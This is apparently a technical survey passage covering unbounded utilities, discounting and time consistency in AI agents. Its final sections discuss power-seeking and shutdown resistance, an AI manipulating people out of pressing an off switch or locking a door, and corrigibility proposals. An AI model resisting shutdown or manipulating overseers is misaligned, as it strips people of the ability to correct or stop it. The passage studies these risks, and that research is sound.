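Short programs can produce huge numbers. Suppose an environment calculates 2ᵐ and shows the agent that many paperclips. Its program needs a fixed number of bits, C, plus about log₂ m bits to specify m, so its weight is about (2^−C)/m. The environment therefore contributes about (2^−C) × 2ᵐ/m to the expected utility. If C is 1,000, this is negligible at first, but it passes 1 at m = 1,010 and nearly doubles each time m increases by 1.

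An agent could avoid this particular series by using probabilities that fall faster. De Blanc's three-step proof shows that no computable rate of decrease is fast enough.

The first is a search, in which a program looks for a beginning of a history whose guaranteed utility reaches a given target. The search runs the program from the third premise on more and more beginnings, for longer and longer, until it finds one that reaches the target. It can't test the beginnings one at a time because the program from the third premise may run forever on some of them.

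The second step defines a function B such that, for every computable function f, B(n) is greater than f(n) for infinitely many n. Given a fixed list of all programs, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs, ignoring those that never finish. If B(n) were greater than f(n) for only finitely many n, some constant c would make f(n) + c greater than B(n) for every n. But a program can refer to its own place in the list, so some program, number m, outputs f(m) + c. B(m) is at least as large as this output, which is a contradiction.

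The third step turns these numbers into environments. Environment n runs program n, uses the output as a target for the search, and gives the agent the resulting percepts regardless of what the agent does. Let p(n) be the smallest of the calculated lower bounds on the probabilities of the first n environments. Since 1/p(n) is computable, B(n) exceeds it for infinitely many n. For each such n, one of the first n environments has a utility of at least B(n) and a probability of at least p(n), so it adds more than 1 to the expected utility. A sum with infinitely many terms greater than 1 can't converge.

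Experience doesn't help, because each environment can begin by reproducing everything the agent has seen so far, and observations that an environment was certain to produce never make it less probable. Choosing a different action doesn't help either, because these environments ignore what the agent does.

### Ways to avoid the theorem

De Blanc names four premises that a designer could change. The simplest change is to use a bounded utility function, which guarantees that expected utility is finite. The 2007 paper concludes that this is the only option for a computable utility function if the rest of the set-up stays the same.

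A designer could also use an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc's example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence, which has no upper limit. Its expected value is finite if probabilities fall fast enough, for instance if program number i has a weight proportional to 2^−i. With a computable policy, that program produces percepts with a complexity of at most about log₂ i plus a constant, so the weighted sum is finite. AIXI's weights fall much more slowly along the list, roughly like 1/i, so the same calculation doesn't show that its sum is finite. Uncomputability alone isn't enough, because a goal about paperclips fails whenever some observations can guarantee arbitrarily many of them, even if no program can compute the exact total.

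The third option is to consider fewer environments. If the environment is a known, finite MDP with a deadline, only finitely many histories are possible, so every expected utility is finite. An agent meant to cope with any environment loses some generality this way, because it can never come to believe it is in an environment it has excluded.

A related proposal keeps all the environments but makes large prizes improbable in proportion to their size, which some researchers call a leverage penalty. If the chance of winning 2ⁿ paperclips were 3/4ⁿ instead of 1/2ⁿ, the expected number would be 3. Standard decision theory can accommodate this. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) extends the theory's classical foundations to unbounded utilities, covering, for example, the normal distribution and any other distribution with a finite mean.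 But de Blanc's proof shows that the penalty would have to be severe: if every computable environment keeps a positive probability, no program can calculate positive lower bounds for all of those probabilities. AIXI's preference for simple programs works against such a penalty, because an enormous prize may have a very short description.

The last option is to make utility depend on something other than percepts. De Blanc says the dependence on percepts is perhaps the paper's most questionable assumption, and compares it to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. The theorem no longer applies if utility depends on the world behind the percepts, as in Hibbard's proposal. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* sketches why a similar result may hold anyway. The sketch uses a program that contains the agent's past observations as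 fixed data and then simulates one long, happy life n times, where n is a huge number that takes little code to specify. If utility rises in proportion to the number of such lives, programs like this cause the same divergence. The sketch relies on disputable assumptions about which parts of a computation count as real, but it suggests that making utility depend on the world doesn't by itself solve the problem.

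### Problems without a universal prior

Unbounded utility causes contradictions even without AIXI's prior. *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (Christiano, 2022) derives one from three assumptions about preferences. The first is that there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. The second is that no lottery is better than itself. The third is that replacing every part of a lottery with something better makes the whole lottery better, even if the lottery has infinitely many parts.

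Suppose a lottery pays 0 paperclips with probability ½, 1 with probability ¼, 3 with probability ⅛, 9 with probability 1/16, and so on. We can improve every prize by replacing 0 with an even chance of 0 or 1, replacing 1 with an even chance of 0 or 3, replacing 3 with an even chance of 0 or 9, and so on. The new lottery should be better, but it is identical to the original, because it also pays 0 with probability ½, 1 with probability ¼, 3 with probability ⅛, and so on.

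Losses make the problem worse. Suppose a lottery gives an agent a gain of 1 with probability ½, a loss of 3 with probability ¼, a gain of 9 with probability ⅛, a loss of 27 with probability 1/16, and so on. The contributions to the expected value are 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875, 2.53, and so on. If we add these in pairs from the start, every pair is negative, so the lottery looks worse than nothing. It looks better than nothing if we set the first aside and pair the rest, because every pair is then positive.

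Several commenters replied that Christiano shouldn't assume preferences over lotteries with infinitely many parts. Christiano answered that our uncertainty about the universe already seems to diverge like the St Petersburg gamble, at least for quantities such as the number of happy people. Christiano finds it more appealing for someone who insists on unbounded utility to stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty than to accept the contradictions. This is a drastic step for the designer of an agent that works by calculating expectations.

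Russell and Isaacs show how such preferences can lead to a sure loss. Lin, who values every dollar equally, owns a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble with prizes in dollars. Somebody across town offers her $100 plus a ticket for a second, independent St Petersburg gamble in exchange for hers. The trip costs $50, so she goes. Just before the exchange, she learns that the second ticket has won $16. Her own unresolved ticket is worth more to her than $116, or any other finite amount, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the second ticket had won, so she was certain to be better off staying at home. Her strategy was therefore dominated, and coherence arguments for maximising expected utility are based on avoiding dominated strategies.

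The principle that Lin violates extends a standard one, which says that if B is better than A given every possible answer to some question, B should be better overall. Decision theorists commonly accept this for questions with finitely many answers, and Russell and Isaacs argue that the same reasons support it for infinitely many. The extended principle doesn't require ordinary bounded utilities. It allows someone to value a trip to the aquarium infinitely more than a trip to the park, as long as the values on each level are bounded and there is no endless series of ever higher levels. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, find another problem. With St Petersburg gambles, a coherent agent can't always be indifferent between two gambles that give every prize the same probability.

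Ord thinks these difficulties are a poor reason to adopt bounded utilities. He replaces the single value "infinity" with the hyperreal numbers, which include many infinite values. One paperclip per step forever is then worth ω, and two per step are worth 2ω. This is an advantage for goals over endless histories, because the ordinary sum is infinite in both cases and doesn't distinguish them. The St Petersburg gamble is worth about log₂ ω, and a 50% chance of it is worth half as much.

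However, the gamble has this value only if the terms are added in order of prize size. Adding them toss by toss gives ω, as Ord acknowledges. For de Blanc's agent, the result could therefore depend on the order in which it lists environments. Hyperreal values also don't stop Lin from making the wasted trip, because any infinite value for her own ticket still exceeds $116.

### The price of a ceiling

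Bounded utility avoids all these contradictions but has problems of its own. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces its probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹.

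Every trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory has one of three unwelcome results. Under a reckless theory, any certain prize is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Under a timid theory, sometimes no increase in the prize makes up for a slight decrease in its probability. The remaining theories violate transitivity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless if its utility function is unbounded and timid if it is bounded.

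Timidity can seem extreme too. If 10¹⁰ happy years already come very close to the upper bound on utility, the agent may reject an even chance of getting 10⁸⁰ years instead, because the other outcome adds one second of misery to the 10¹⁰ years.

The value of an action can also depend on things it doesn't affect. Suppose an agent's utility is n/(n + 1,000), where n is the number of paperclips ever made. The agent can make 1,000 more for certain or take an even chance of making 10,000 more. If none have been made, the certain option adds 0.5 and the gamble about 0.45, so the agent takes the certain option. If a million have already been made, the gamble adds about five times as much as the certain option, so the agent gambles. Beckstead and Thomas find this dependence especially implausible in ethics, where the value of helping people in poverty could depend on how well life went long ago in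 a distant galaxy.

Russell and Isaacs argue against unbounded preferences but admit that they aren't sure what to think. They cite the objection that, under a bounded utility function, a thousand years of bliss would be worth less than a chocolate bar today if the bliss came late enough.

Ignoring improbable outcomes instead of limiting utility works badly for goals over histories. In an unpredictable environment, nearly every long history is extremely improbable, so the agent would ignore almost everything that could happen. Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version, which groups outcomes by value and gives almost no weight to the best and worst extremes. But near the cut-off for these extremes, a tiny change in probability can outweigh any difference in the value of the outcome.

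A bounded agent's behavior depends on where its ceiling is. If utility equals the number of happy years up to 10³⁰, the agent accepts the devil's first 30 trades, which leave it with a 97% chance of reaching the ceiling, and refuses the next. But it also prefers a 1 in 10²¹ chance of 10³⁰ years to 100 million years for certain. In the discussion of the impossibility results, Christiano was less worried by large but bounded utilities, because an agent with them can do well by staying sane, keeping its options open and learning more about its situation.

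## Discounting, horizons and changing one's plans

To keep the value of an endless history finite, designers can cap utility, but they more often discount later rewards or ignore everything beyond some horizon. The examples so far have mostly taken a discount factor such as 0.9 or 0.99 as given. But this choice determines which plans are worth making, whether an agent will later want to carry them out, and sometimes whether an optimal policy exists.

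### Six ways to weigh the future

In 1937 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed valuing a sequence of rewards by a weighted sum in which each weight depends on how far in the future the reward is. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) let the weights also depend on the agent's age. At step k, the agent gives a reward at step t the weight d(k, t) and maximises the expected sum of the weighted rewards from step k onwards. The table shows five common choices of weights, along with average reward, which is a limit instead of a weighted sum.

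| Scheme | Weight at step k of a reward at step t | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to a fixed step m, then 0 | The designer knows when the agent's work will end |
| Sliding horizon | 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | Nothing further ahead ever matters, however old the agent is |
| Geometric | γ^(t−k) | Every step of delay costs the same fraction |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t−k)) | A delay soon costs more than an equal delay later |
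| Power | t^−β, with β above 1 | The agent should look further ahead as it gets older |
| Average reward | Equal for all steps | Only the long run matters, and the average settles down |

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, measures how far ahead an agent looks by its effective horizon, the number of steps after which at most half of the remaining weight is left. With geometric discounting, this is 7 steps if γ is 0.9 and 69 if γ is 0.99, whatever the agent's age. With weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), which are close to power discounting with β = 2, the effective horizon equals the agent's age, so an agent at step 1,000 looks about 1,000 steps ahead. Hutter finds this appealing because the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale in advance. Any fixed horizon is too short for some task; five moves, for example, are enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

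Geometric discounting can also be interpreted as the risk that a run ends early. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) explain in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that if every step has the same probability 1 − γ of ending the run, the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum. They add that this interpretation can be inaccurate when the risk depends on what the agent does. For example, a single γ can't represent the risk to a robot that is more likely to break down on the stairs than in the corridor.

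### When an agent keeps to its plan

Lattimore and Hutter cite experiments in which many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic weights produce this reversal. If κ is 1 per day, the $100 is worth 100/31, or about 3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or about 3.44. Thirty days later, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth only 55. A geometric discounter never switches, because the extra day multiplies the value of the $110 by γ however far away the payments are.

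An agent is time-consistent if, in every environment, the plan it prefers at one step is still the plan it prefers at later steps. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds exactly when the agent's later weights are a rescaling of its first ones. For every step k there must be a positive number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

This condition is sufficient because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of plans. It is necessary because, if the ratio between the weights of two steps changes, a designer can build an environment in which the agent's preference reverses. The agent chooses between a reward at one step and a reward at the other, and the rewards are sized so that one option is slightly better under the old ratio and slightly worse under the new one.

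In a sliding scheme, a reward's weight w(n) depends only on its delay of n steps. A reward that is n steps away tomorrow is n + 1 steps away today. Consistency therefore requires w(n + 1) to be the same multiple of w(n) for every n, which makes the weights geometric. The economist Robert Strotz found this for continuous time in 1955. Fixed lifetimes and power discounting are also consistent, but they aren't sliding schemes because their weights depend on the date rather than the delay. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives its agents a fixed lifetime to keep their plans consistent.

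Lattimore and Hutter show how badly an inconsistent agent can do in an environment where, as in the earlier 1 − 1/t example, waiting always makes the reward slightly larger. At each step the agent can stop and collect a single reward, or continue. Stopping after t delays earns (t + 1)/(t + 2), so the agent gets 1/2 if it stops immediately and 2/3 if it stops after one delay.

An agent with a sliding horizon of two steps compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and decides to wait. At that step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and decides to wait again. It always intends to stop at the next step, and it never collects anything.

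A geometric discounter values stopping after t delays at γ^t(t + 1)/(t + 2). The table gives these values for γ = 0.9.

| Delays before stopping | Reward | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.6075 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 0.5832 |

The agent plans to stop after two delays and does so, because stopping is then worth 0.75 and waiting once more is worth 0.72. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives the general rule that an agent should wait as long as the reward grows faster than discounting shrinks it. With γ = 0.9, a delay is worthwhile if it raises the reward by more than 11.1%. The first delay raises it by 33%, the second by 12.5% and the third by only 6.7%.

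Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent loses little by changing its plans, as measured by its original weights, if the differences between its successive sets of weights add up to little. A geometric discounter therefore loses little from rounding errors in its weights or from ignoring rewards beyond a sufficiently distant cut-off. Many game-playing programs use a short sliding horizon and seldom have problems as a result. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that this is probably because few games reward delay in the way their example does.

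### Starting the clock once

Hyperbolic weights cause inconsistency only if the agent restarts them at every step. If it keeps the weight it first gave each step, the weights satisfy the theorem's condition. With κ = 1 and the first step numbered 1, these fixed weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which is power discounting with β = 1.

An agent whose discounting reflects an unknown risk has a good reason to keep its original weights. Suppose it doesn't know its probability of surviving each step and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Its probability of surviving n steps is then 1/(n + 1), so it discounts hyperbolically. Tannira and Bettencourt argue that hyperbolic discounting can be a rational response to such hazards instead of just a matter of taste. After surviving ten steps, the agent has learned that the risk is probably low, and its probability of surviving n more is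 11/(11 + n). This is 11 times the weight it originally gave to the same step. An agent that learns from its own survival therefore becomes more patient with age and keeps to its plans.

The agent's policy must then depend on the time as well as the state, because the same delay matters less later on. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) compared two learning agents with hyperbolic discounting on 50 Atari games. The consistent agent kept its original discount weights, while the inconsistent one restarted them at every step, as in earlier work by Fedus and colleagues. The consistent agent did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18% and a mean of 40%. It also kept a considerable advantage over an inconsistent agent that received the time as an input, so the extra input alone doesn't explain the result. The test used only three training runs per game.

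In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated several discount schemes in one small environment. At any time the agent can take a reward of 4 or spend six steps on a journey that ends with a reward of 1,000. The agent knows the environment and plans up to ten steps ahead, and each run lasts 200 steps.

- With geometric discounting, the agent always took the small reward if γ was 0.4 or less, for a total of 792. If γ was 0.6 or more, it always made the journey, for a total of 33,000. At 0.5 it switched erratically between the two.
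- With hyperbolic discounting and κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take one more small reward and then set out. It never set out. At the other values of κ, it kept to its plans.
- With power discounting and β = 1.01, the agent took small rewards for about 100 steps, then began making the journey, and eventually did nothing else. It earned 15,412 and never departed from its plan.

However, the settings don't fit the formulas. With κ = 1.8, a reward of 1,000 on the sixth step has a weight of 0.1, so it is worth 100 at the start, while the six small rewards together are worth less than 8. An agent that followed the formula would set out immediately, and so would the power discounter. The simulations illustrate procrastination and growing patience, but they are poor evidence about which values of κ or β produce them.

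### Average reward

A designer who doesn't want to favour early rewards can have the agent maximise its average reward per step over an endless run. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) describes a robot that repeatedly chooses between two loops. The printer loop takes 5 steps and earns 5, and the mail loop takes 10 steps and earns 20. (The paper's text gives the mail reward as 10, but its averages and threshold are correct only if it is 20.) The mail loop has the higher average, at 2 per step compared with 1. A geometric discounter still chooses the printer loop if γ is below about 0.803, because the mail reward comes later and is discounted more.

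Raising γ solves this problem but not every similar one. Schneckenreither cites a proof that, however close γ is to 1, discounting can still select the wrong policy in some environment. Within any one finite MDP, though, some policy, called Blackwell optimal, is optimal for every discount factor from a critical value up to 1. The critical value is hard to find without knowing the MDP, and designers face the same difficulty with the limit of discount factors in LTL learning. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that, for a finite set of problems that all end within a fixed time, one discount factor below 1 is high enough for all of them. The paper applies this to training language models to reason, where discounting encourages shorter answers.

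Average reward ignores anything that happens only finitely often. Dewanto and Gallagher therefore recommend Blackwell optimality, which also takes early rewards into account, for tasks that end. Average reward also ignores early mistakes, so a robot could spend its first million steps in the server room without lowering its long-run average, provided it could get out again.

*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives a condition under which an agent's best long-run average reward is the same from every starting state. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, ignoring states that it is bound to leave for good. If a door locks permanently behind a robot, the best average may depend on which side of the door the robot starts on.

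Outside finite MDPs, the long-run average reward may not exist. Hutter gives the example of a reward that is 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on. The running average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. The discounted value of the future can also fail to converge. If rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and γ is 0.9, this value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, alternates forever between about 0.53 and 0.47, although the long-run average is ½. Hutter proves that if both the long-run average and the limit of the discounted value exist, they are equal. This holds in any environment and for any non-increasing discount weights with a finite sum.

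An optimal policy may not exist either. Without discounting, the stopping example has none, just like the 1 − 1/t example. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if there are finitely many actions and observations and the weights have a finite sum. Geometric and power weights have a finite sum, but the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … do not. With such weights, an optimal policy is guaranteed only in environments where expected rewards shrink fast enough.

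### Agents that expect to change their minds

An agent that knows its weights will change can plan for this. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. Each player chooses one action and expects the later players to follow their own weights.

In their example, the agent weights the rewards of the first three steps at 2, 1 and 2, but at the second step it will weight the second and third rewards at 3 and 1. It can take a reward of 4 now, which is worth 8. Or it can take 1 now and then choose between an impatient option, which gives 3 at the second step, and a patient one, which gives 1 at the second step and 3 at the third. By its present weights, taking the 1 is worth 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 in total if it is later patient and 2 + 3 = 5 if it is impatient. But at the second step the impatient option will be worth 9 and the patient one 6, so the agent would choose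 the impatient one. It should therefore take the 4 now, because 8 is more than the 5 it would otherwise get.

Foreseeing one's own inconsistency doesn't remove the harm it causes. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes a related result by the economist David Laibson about people who give the present extra weight and discount the rest of the future geometrically. They save less than they would with geometric discounting alone, even if they foresee their own impatience.

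Lattimore and Hutter prove that the players always have an equilibrium, a policy that no player can gain by abandoning alone, but there may be several. In the stopping example with a two-step horizon, one equilibrium is to stop at any odd step, which earns 1/2, and another is to stop at any even step, which earns 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter consider this ambiguity another reason to use consistent weights from the start.

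### Objectives with different discount rates

Geometric discounting guarantees consistency for a single objective, but an agent often serves several. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of a household robot working for a couple, Alice and Bob, who may not be equally patient.

The problem arises even for one person with two aims. In what Pitis calls the Procrastinator's Peril, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

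| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. But the next day the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it puts off work for another day. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

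Pitis proves that no Markov reward can in general combine objectives with different time preferences. The proof assumes that each objective and the combination satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and are time-consistent. It also assumes that if two options rank equally under every objective, they rank equally under the combination. Finally, it assumes that the method of combining objectives works for any set of them and gives each one some influence.

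The combined value must then be a weighted sum, such as w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. One step of delay turns the future part of this sum into w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. For the combined agent to be consistent with a Markov reward, this result must equal the original sum multiplied by a single factor γ. Since V₁ and V₂ can vary independently, γ₁ and γ₂ must both equal γ. Objectives with different discount factors therefore can't be combined in this way.

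Letting the weights depend on history fixes this. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. In the example, both weights start at 1, and after a day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Always working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing for one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work as planned.

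This reward is non-Markovian, but the agent needs to remember only one extra number for each objective. If the discount factors are constant, as they are here, it only needs to know how many days have passed. If they depend on states and actions, the numbers summarise the agent's history so far.

To stay consistent, the agent must follow its first-day preferences on every later day. Play loses weight much faster than work, so after ten days its weight relative to work is below 0.3% of what it was at the start. Pitis argues that a long-lived agent shouldn't be bound by its initial preferences, because preferences change and later generations shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' wishes. One compromise is to reset the weights every N steps, but the agent then plays once after every reset.

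Pitis prefers to discount the past. At each step, the new weights are η times the weights that consistency requires plus 1 − η times the preferences people hold at the time. If η is 1, the first day's preferences always determine the weights, and if η is 0, past commitments have no effect. Pitis tests this by supposing that, during the first ten days, the agent's owner gradually comes to value an occasional day of play instead of constant play. The table gives the best behaviour for several values of η, and its value according to the first day's preferences.

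| η | Behaviour | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 days, then every tenth day | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 days, then every tenth day | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play every tenth day | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 days, then play every tenth day | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |

With η = 0.98, the plan loses less than 0.1% of the value achievable under the first day's objective, and the owner's new preferences still prevail after about 50 days. The loss is small because the first day's objective heavily discounts the distant future. Handing over control would lose more of that value if both objectives had discount factors close to 1. Pitis doesn't derive the right value of η from the axioms, so the designer has to decide how long an early commitment should bind the people who come later.

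## Power-seeking and shutdown under each kind of goal

Resetting an agent's priorities, as Pitis suggests, is possible only if the agent lets people change it or switch it off. It may have a reason to resist, because an agent that is off can do little for most goals. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of many final goals to favour the same means, such as staying operational or keeping options open. The strength of this tendency depends on what the goals assign value to.

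Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes one of their environments, where an agent can enter the left room, enter the right room or shut down permanently. Either room gives it further choices, while the shutdown state leads only to itself. Turner later extended the comparison from states to histories.

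### Flipping pixels

In Turner's example, an agent sees a picture of four pixels, each black or white, and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", meaning its later choices no longer affect what it sees. Otherwise its choices continue to affect it through the last step.

Only one observation history is possible after the agent flips the first pixel. If it flips the second instead, it chooses among four pixels 49 more times. Each sequence of choices produces a different sequence of pictures, so there are 4⁴⁹ possible histories, or about 3.2 × 10²⁹.

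Suppose a utility function gives every observation history a different value, and these values are shuffled among the histories in every possible way. One history follows the first pixel and 4⁴⁹ follow the second. Each has the highest value of these in an equal share of the shuffles, so the second pixel is the better choice in 4⁴⁹/(4⁴⁹ + 1) of them. If some values are equal, the second pixel is at least as good as the first in at least that fraction.

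The same reasoning applies to a partial loss of control. If the first move restricted the agent to two pixels instead of killing it, 2⁴⁹ histories would remain, and the odds in favour of keeping all four pixels would be 2⁴⁹ (about 560 trillion) to 1. Similarly, a chess program that looks ahead but scores the resulting positions at random plays better the further it looks, because a move that leaves more options has more chances of leading to a high score.

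The tendency is weaker for rewards on states. Turner lets the state record the picture, the time and whether the agent is alive. He also assumes that the final state lasts forever and that the agent maximises its average reward, so only the final state matters. A dead agent can reach one final state, and Turner counts 16 for a living agent, one for each picture, so survival is better for 16/17 of the shuffled reward functions, or about 94%. However, an agent that must flip one pixel at every step can reach only half of the pictures after exactly 50 flips, which makes the fraction 8/9, or about 89%. The huge number of histories no longer strengthens the tendency, because histories with the same final state have the same value.

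The tendency disappears for action-observation histories. A dead agent can still choose pixels, and the history includes those choices even though they change nothing, so 4⁴⁹ histories follow the first pixel too. Each of these can be paired with a history that follows the second pixel. Swapping the values within every pair turns a utility function that makes dying the better choice into one that makes the second pixel better, and vice versa. Leaving ties aside, each choice is therefore better for exactly half of the functions.

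| What the goal scores | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after flipping the second pixel | Share for which the second pixel is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 16 (8 if every step must flip a pixel) | 16/17 (8/9) |
| Observation history | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹/(4⁴⁹ + 1) |
| Action-observation history | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | 1/2 |

An agent with a randomly chosen goal of the last kind would behave much like Shah's twitching robot. This result assumes that nothing in the environment happens by chance. If some things do, the result depends on the details.

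### Goals that nobody draws at random

These fractions of utility functions are probabilities only if every shuffled version is equally likely. Designers don't choose goals by shuffling, and training doesn't produce them that way.

Suppose simpler goals are more likely, as under AIXI's weights. Swapping the value of the death history with that of another history turns a function that makes dying optimal into one that makes survival optimal, and there are 4⁴⁹ such swaps. But specifying the other history takes up to 98 bits, which can reduce a function's weight by a factor of 2⁹⁸, or 4⁴⁹. All the new functions together may therefore weigh no more than the original. Turner has since called the comparison correct but practically irrelevant to making AI safe, because trained agents aren't optimal and rewards in training modify an agent instead of serving as its goal.

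Later work weakened the assumptions. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli showed that the agent needn't be optimal, as long as changing its goal can redirect its choice towards any of many options. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered only the reward functions that an agent might learn, namely those that lead to optimal behaviour in every state it visited in training.

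The trained agent then reaches a new situation from which it can get only to states it never visited in training, including shutdown. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 5 once, and another state gives 3 on each visit, with repeated visits worth 1.5 times a single visit after discounting. Shutdown is then worth 5, and returning to the other state is worth 4.5. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown is worth only 3 and returning to the other state is worth 7.5. The swap doesn't affect behaviour in training, so training can't rule out either reward function. With nine such states to return to, each function that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that don't. If all these functions are equally likely, the probability that the agent shuts down is at most 10%.

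The philosopher David Thorstad rejects this last assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake either, even if they have never seen one. Current AI systems also learn general features of situations, so an agent that has learned to honour some shutdown requests may well honour new ones. Thorstad admits that these systems don't always generalise correctly, but an argument that they will resist shutdown then needs evidence about how they generalise, and counting reward functions can't provide it.

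Avoiding shutdown also falls short of seizing power. Turner noted that the theorems don't directly show that agents will seek money or social influence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that the argument implies catastrophe only if agents consider disempowering humanity necessary to prevent shutdown. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that agents tend to seek power but thinks it may have little predictive value, partly because options can't always be ranked by how much power they give.

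### Remaining in control

A designer can choose a goal deliberately instead of drawing one at random. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes wants an AI that lets people switch it off, repairs the switch if it breaks, and doesn't press the switch itself or persuade anyone else to. He doubts that a goal purely about future states can produce this behavior. He sketches an AI that scores each plan separately on how well it fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control", then picks a plan that does well on both.

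Byrnes's AI scores each plan on how many paperclips it would produce and on whether people would stay in control. Only the paperclip score is a ranking of future states, because people could lose control along the way and regain it by the end. A plan to build a successor that resists shutdown would get a low score for control. Byrnes accepts that his AI would make fewer paperclips than one that cared only about paperclips.

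A commenter objected that a preference over histories can still reward manipulation. Byrnes had proposed a ranking in which the best outcome is that he doesn't press the off switch, the next best is that he presses it and the AI turns off, and the worst is that he presses it and the AI stays on. An AI with these preferences gains by talking him out of pressing the switch or blocking his way to it. If the ranking put being switched off first, the AI would gain by provoking him into pressing it.

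Making the first two outcomes equally good isn't enough either. The LTL formula G(if pressed then X off) is true whenever nobody presses the switch, even if that's because the AI has locked the door. According to the commenter, people want a causal link, so that the AI would turn off if they tried to switch it off. This is a counterfactual claim, about what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. It resembles the modal tasks of Skalse and Abate, which can't be judged from the history alone.

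Byrnes replied that the ranking could cover everything that happens in the world, including inside the AI. Histories in which the AI disables the switch or manipulates people would rank low, and the score could also depend on what the AI was trying to do. The commenter agreed that this could work in principle but saw a self-reference problem. If the best history contains an AI that follows a simple rule, an AI that searches all possible histories and then imitates that rule is a different AI.

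The commenter wavered on the question and did not settle it. Byrnes said the idea he had in mind involves causality, counterfactuals and self-reference, and he stopped calling it a preference over trajectories. His proposal is therefore broader than a utility function over an agent's actions and observations.

Another commenter warned that an AI that is good at planning would learn to fool whatever part of it recognises human control. Byrnes compared the AI to Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. She would refuse a machine that only made her believe she had saved it, because she judges plans by her own understanding of what they would do. But he admitted that Sally and a colleague might disagree about whether moving every tree and animal to another planet counts as saving the rainforest. An AI's idea of human control could differ from ours in similarly strange cases, and Byrnes left this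 problem open.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) tries to avoid both manipulation and resistance without teaching the AI what human control means. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, measured as the time until shutdown. Such an agent may prefer making five paperclips to making three before a shutdown at noon, but it has no preference between any trajectory that ends at noon and any that ends at midnight.

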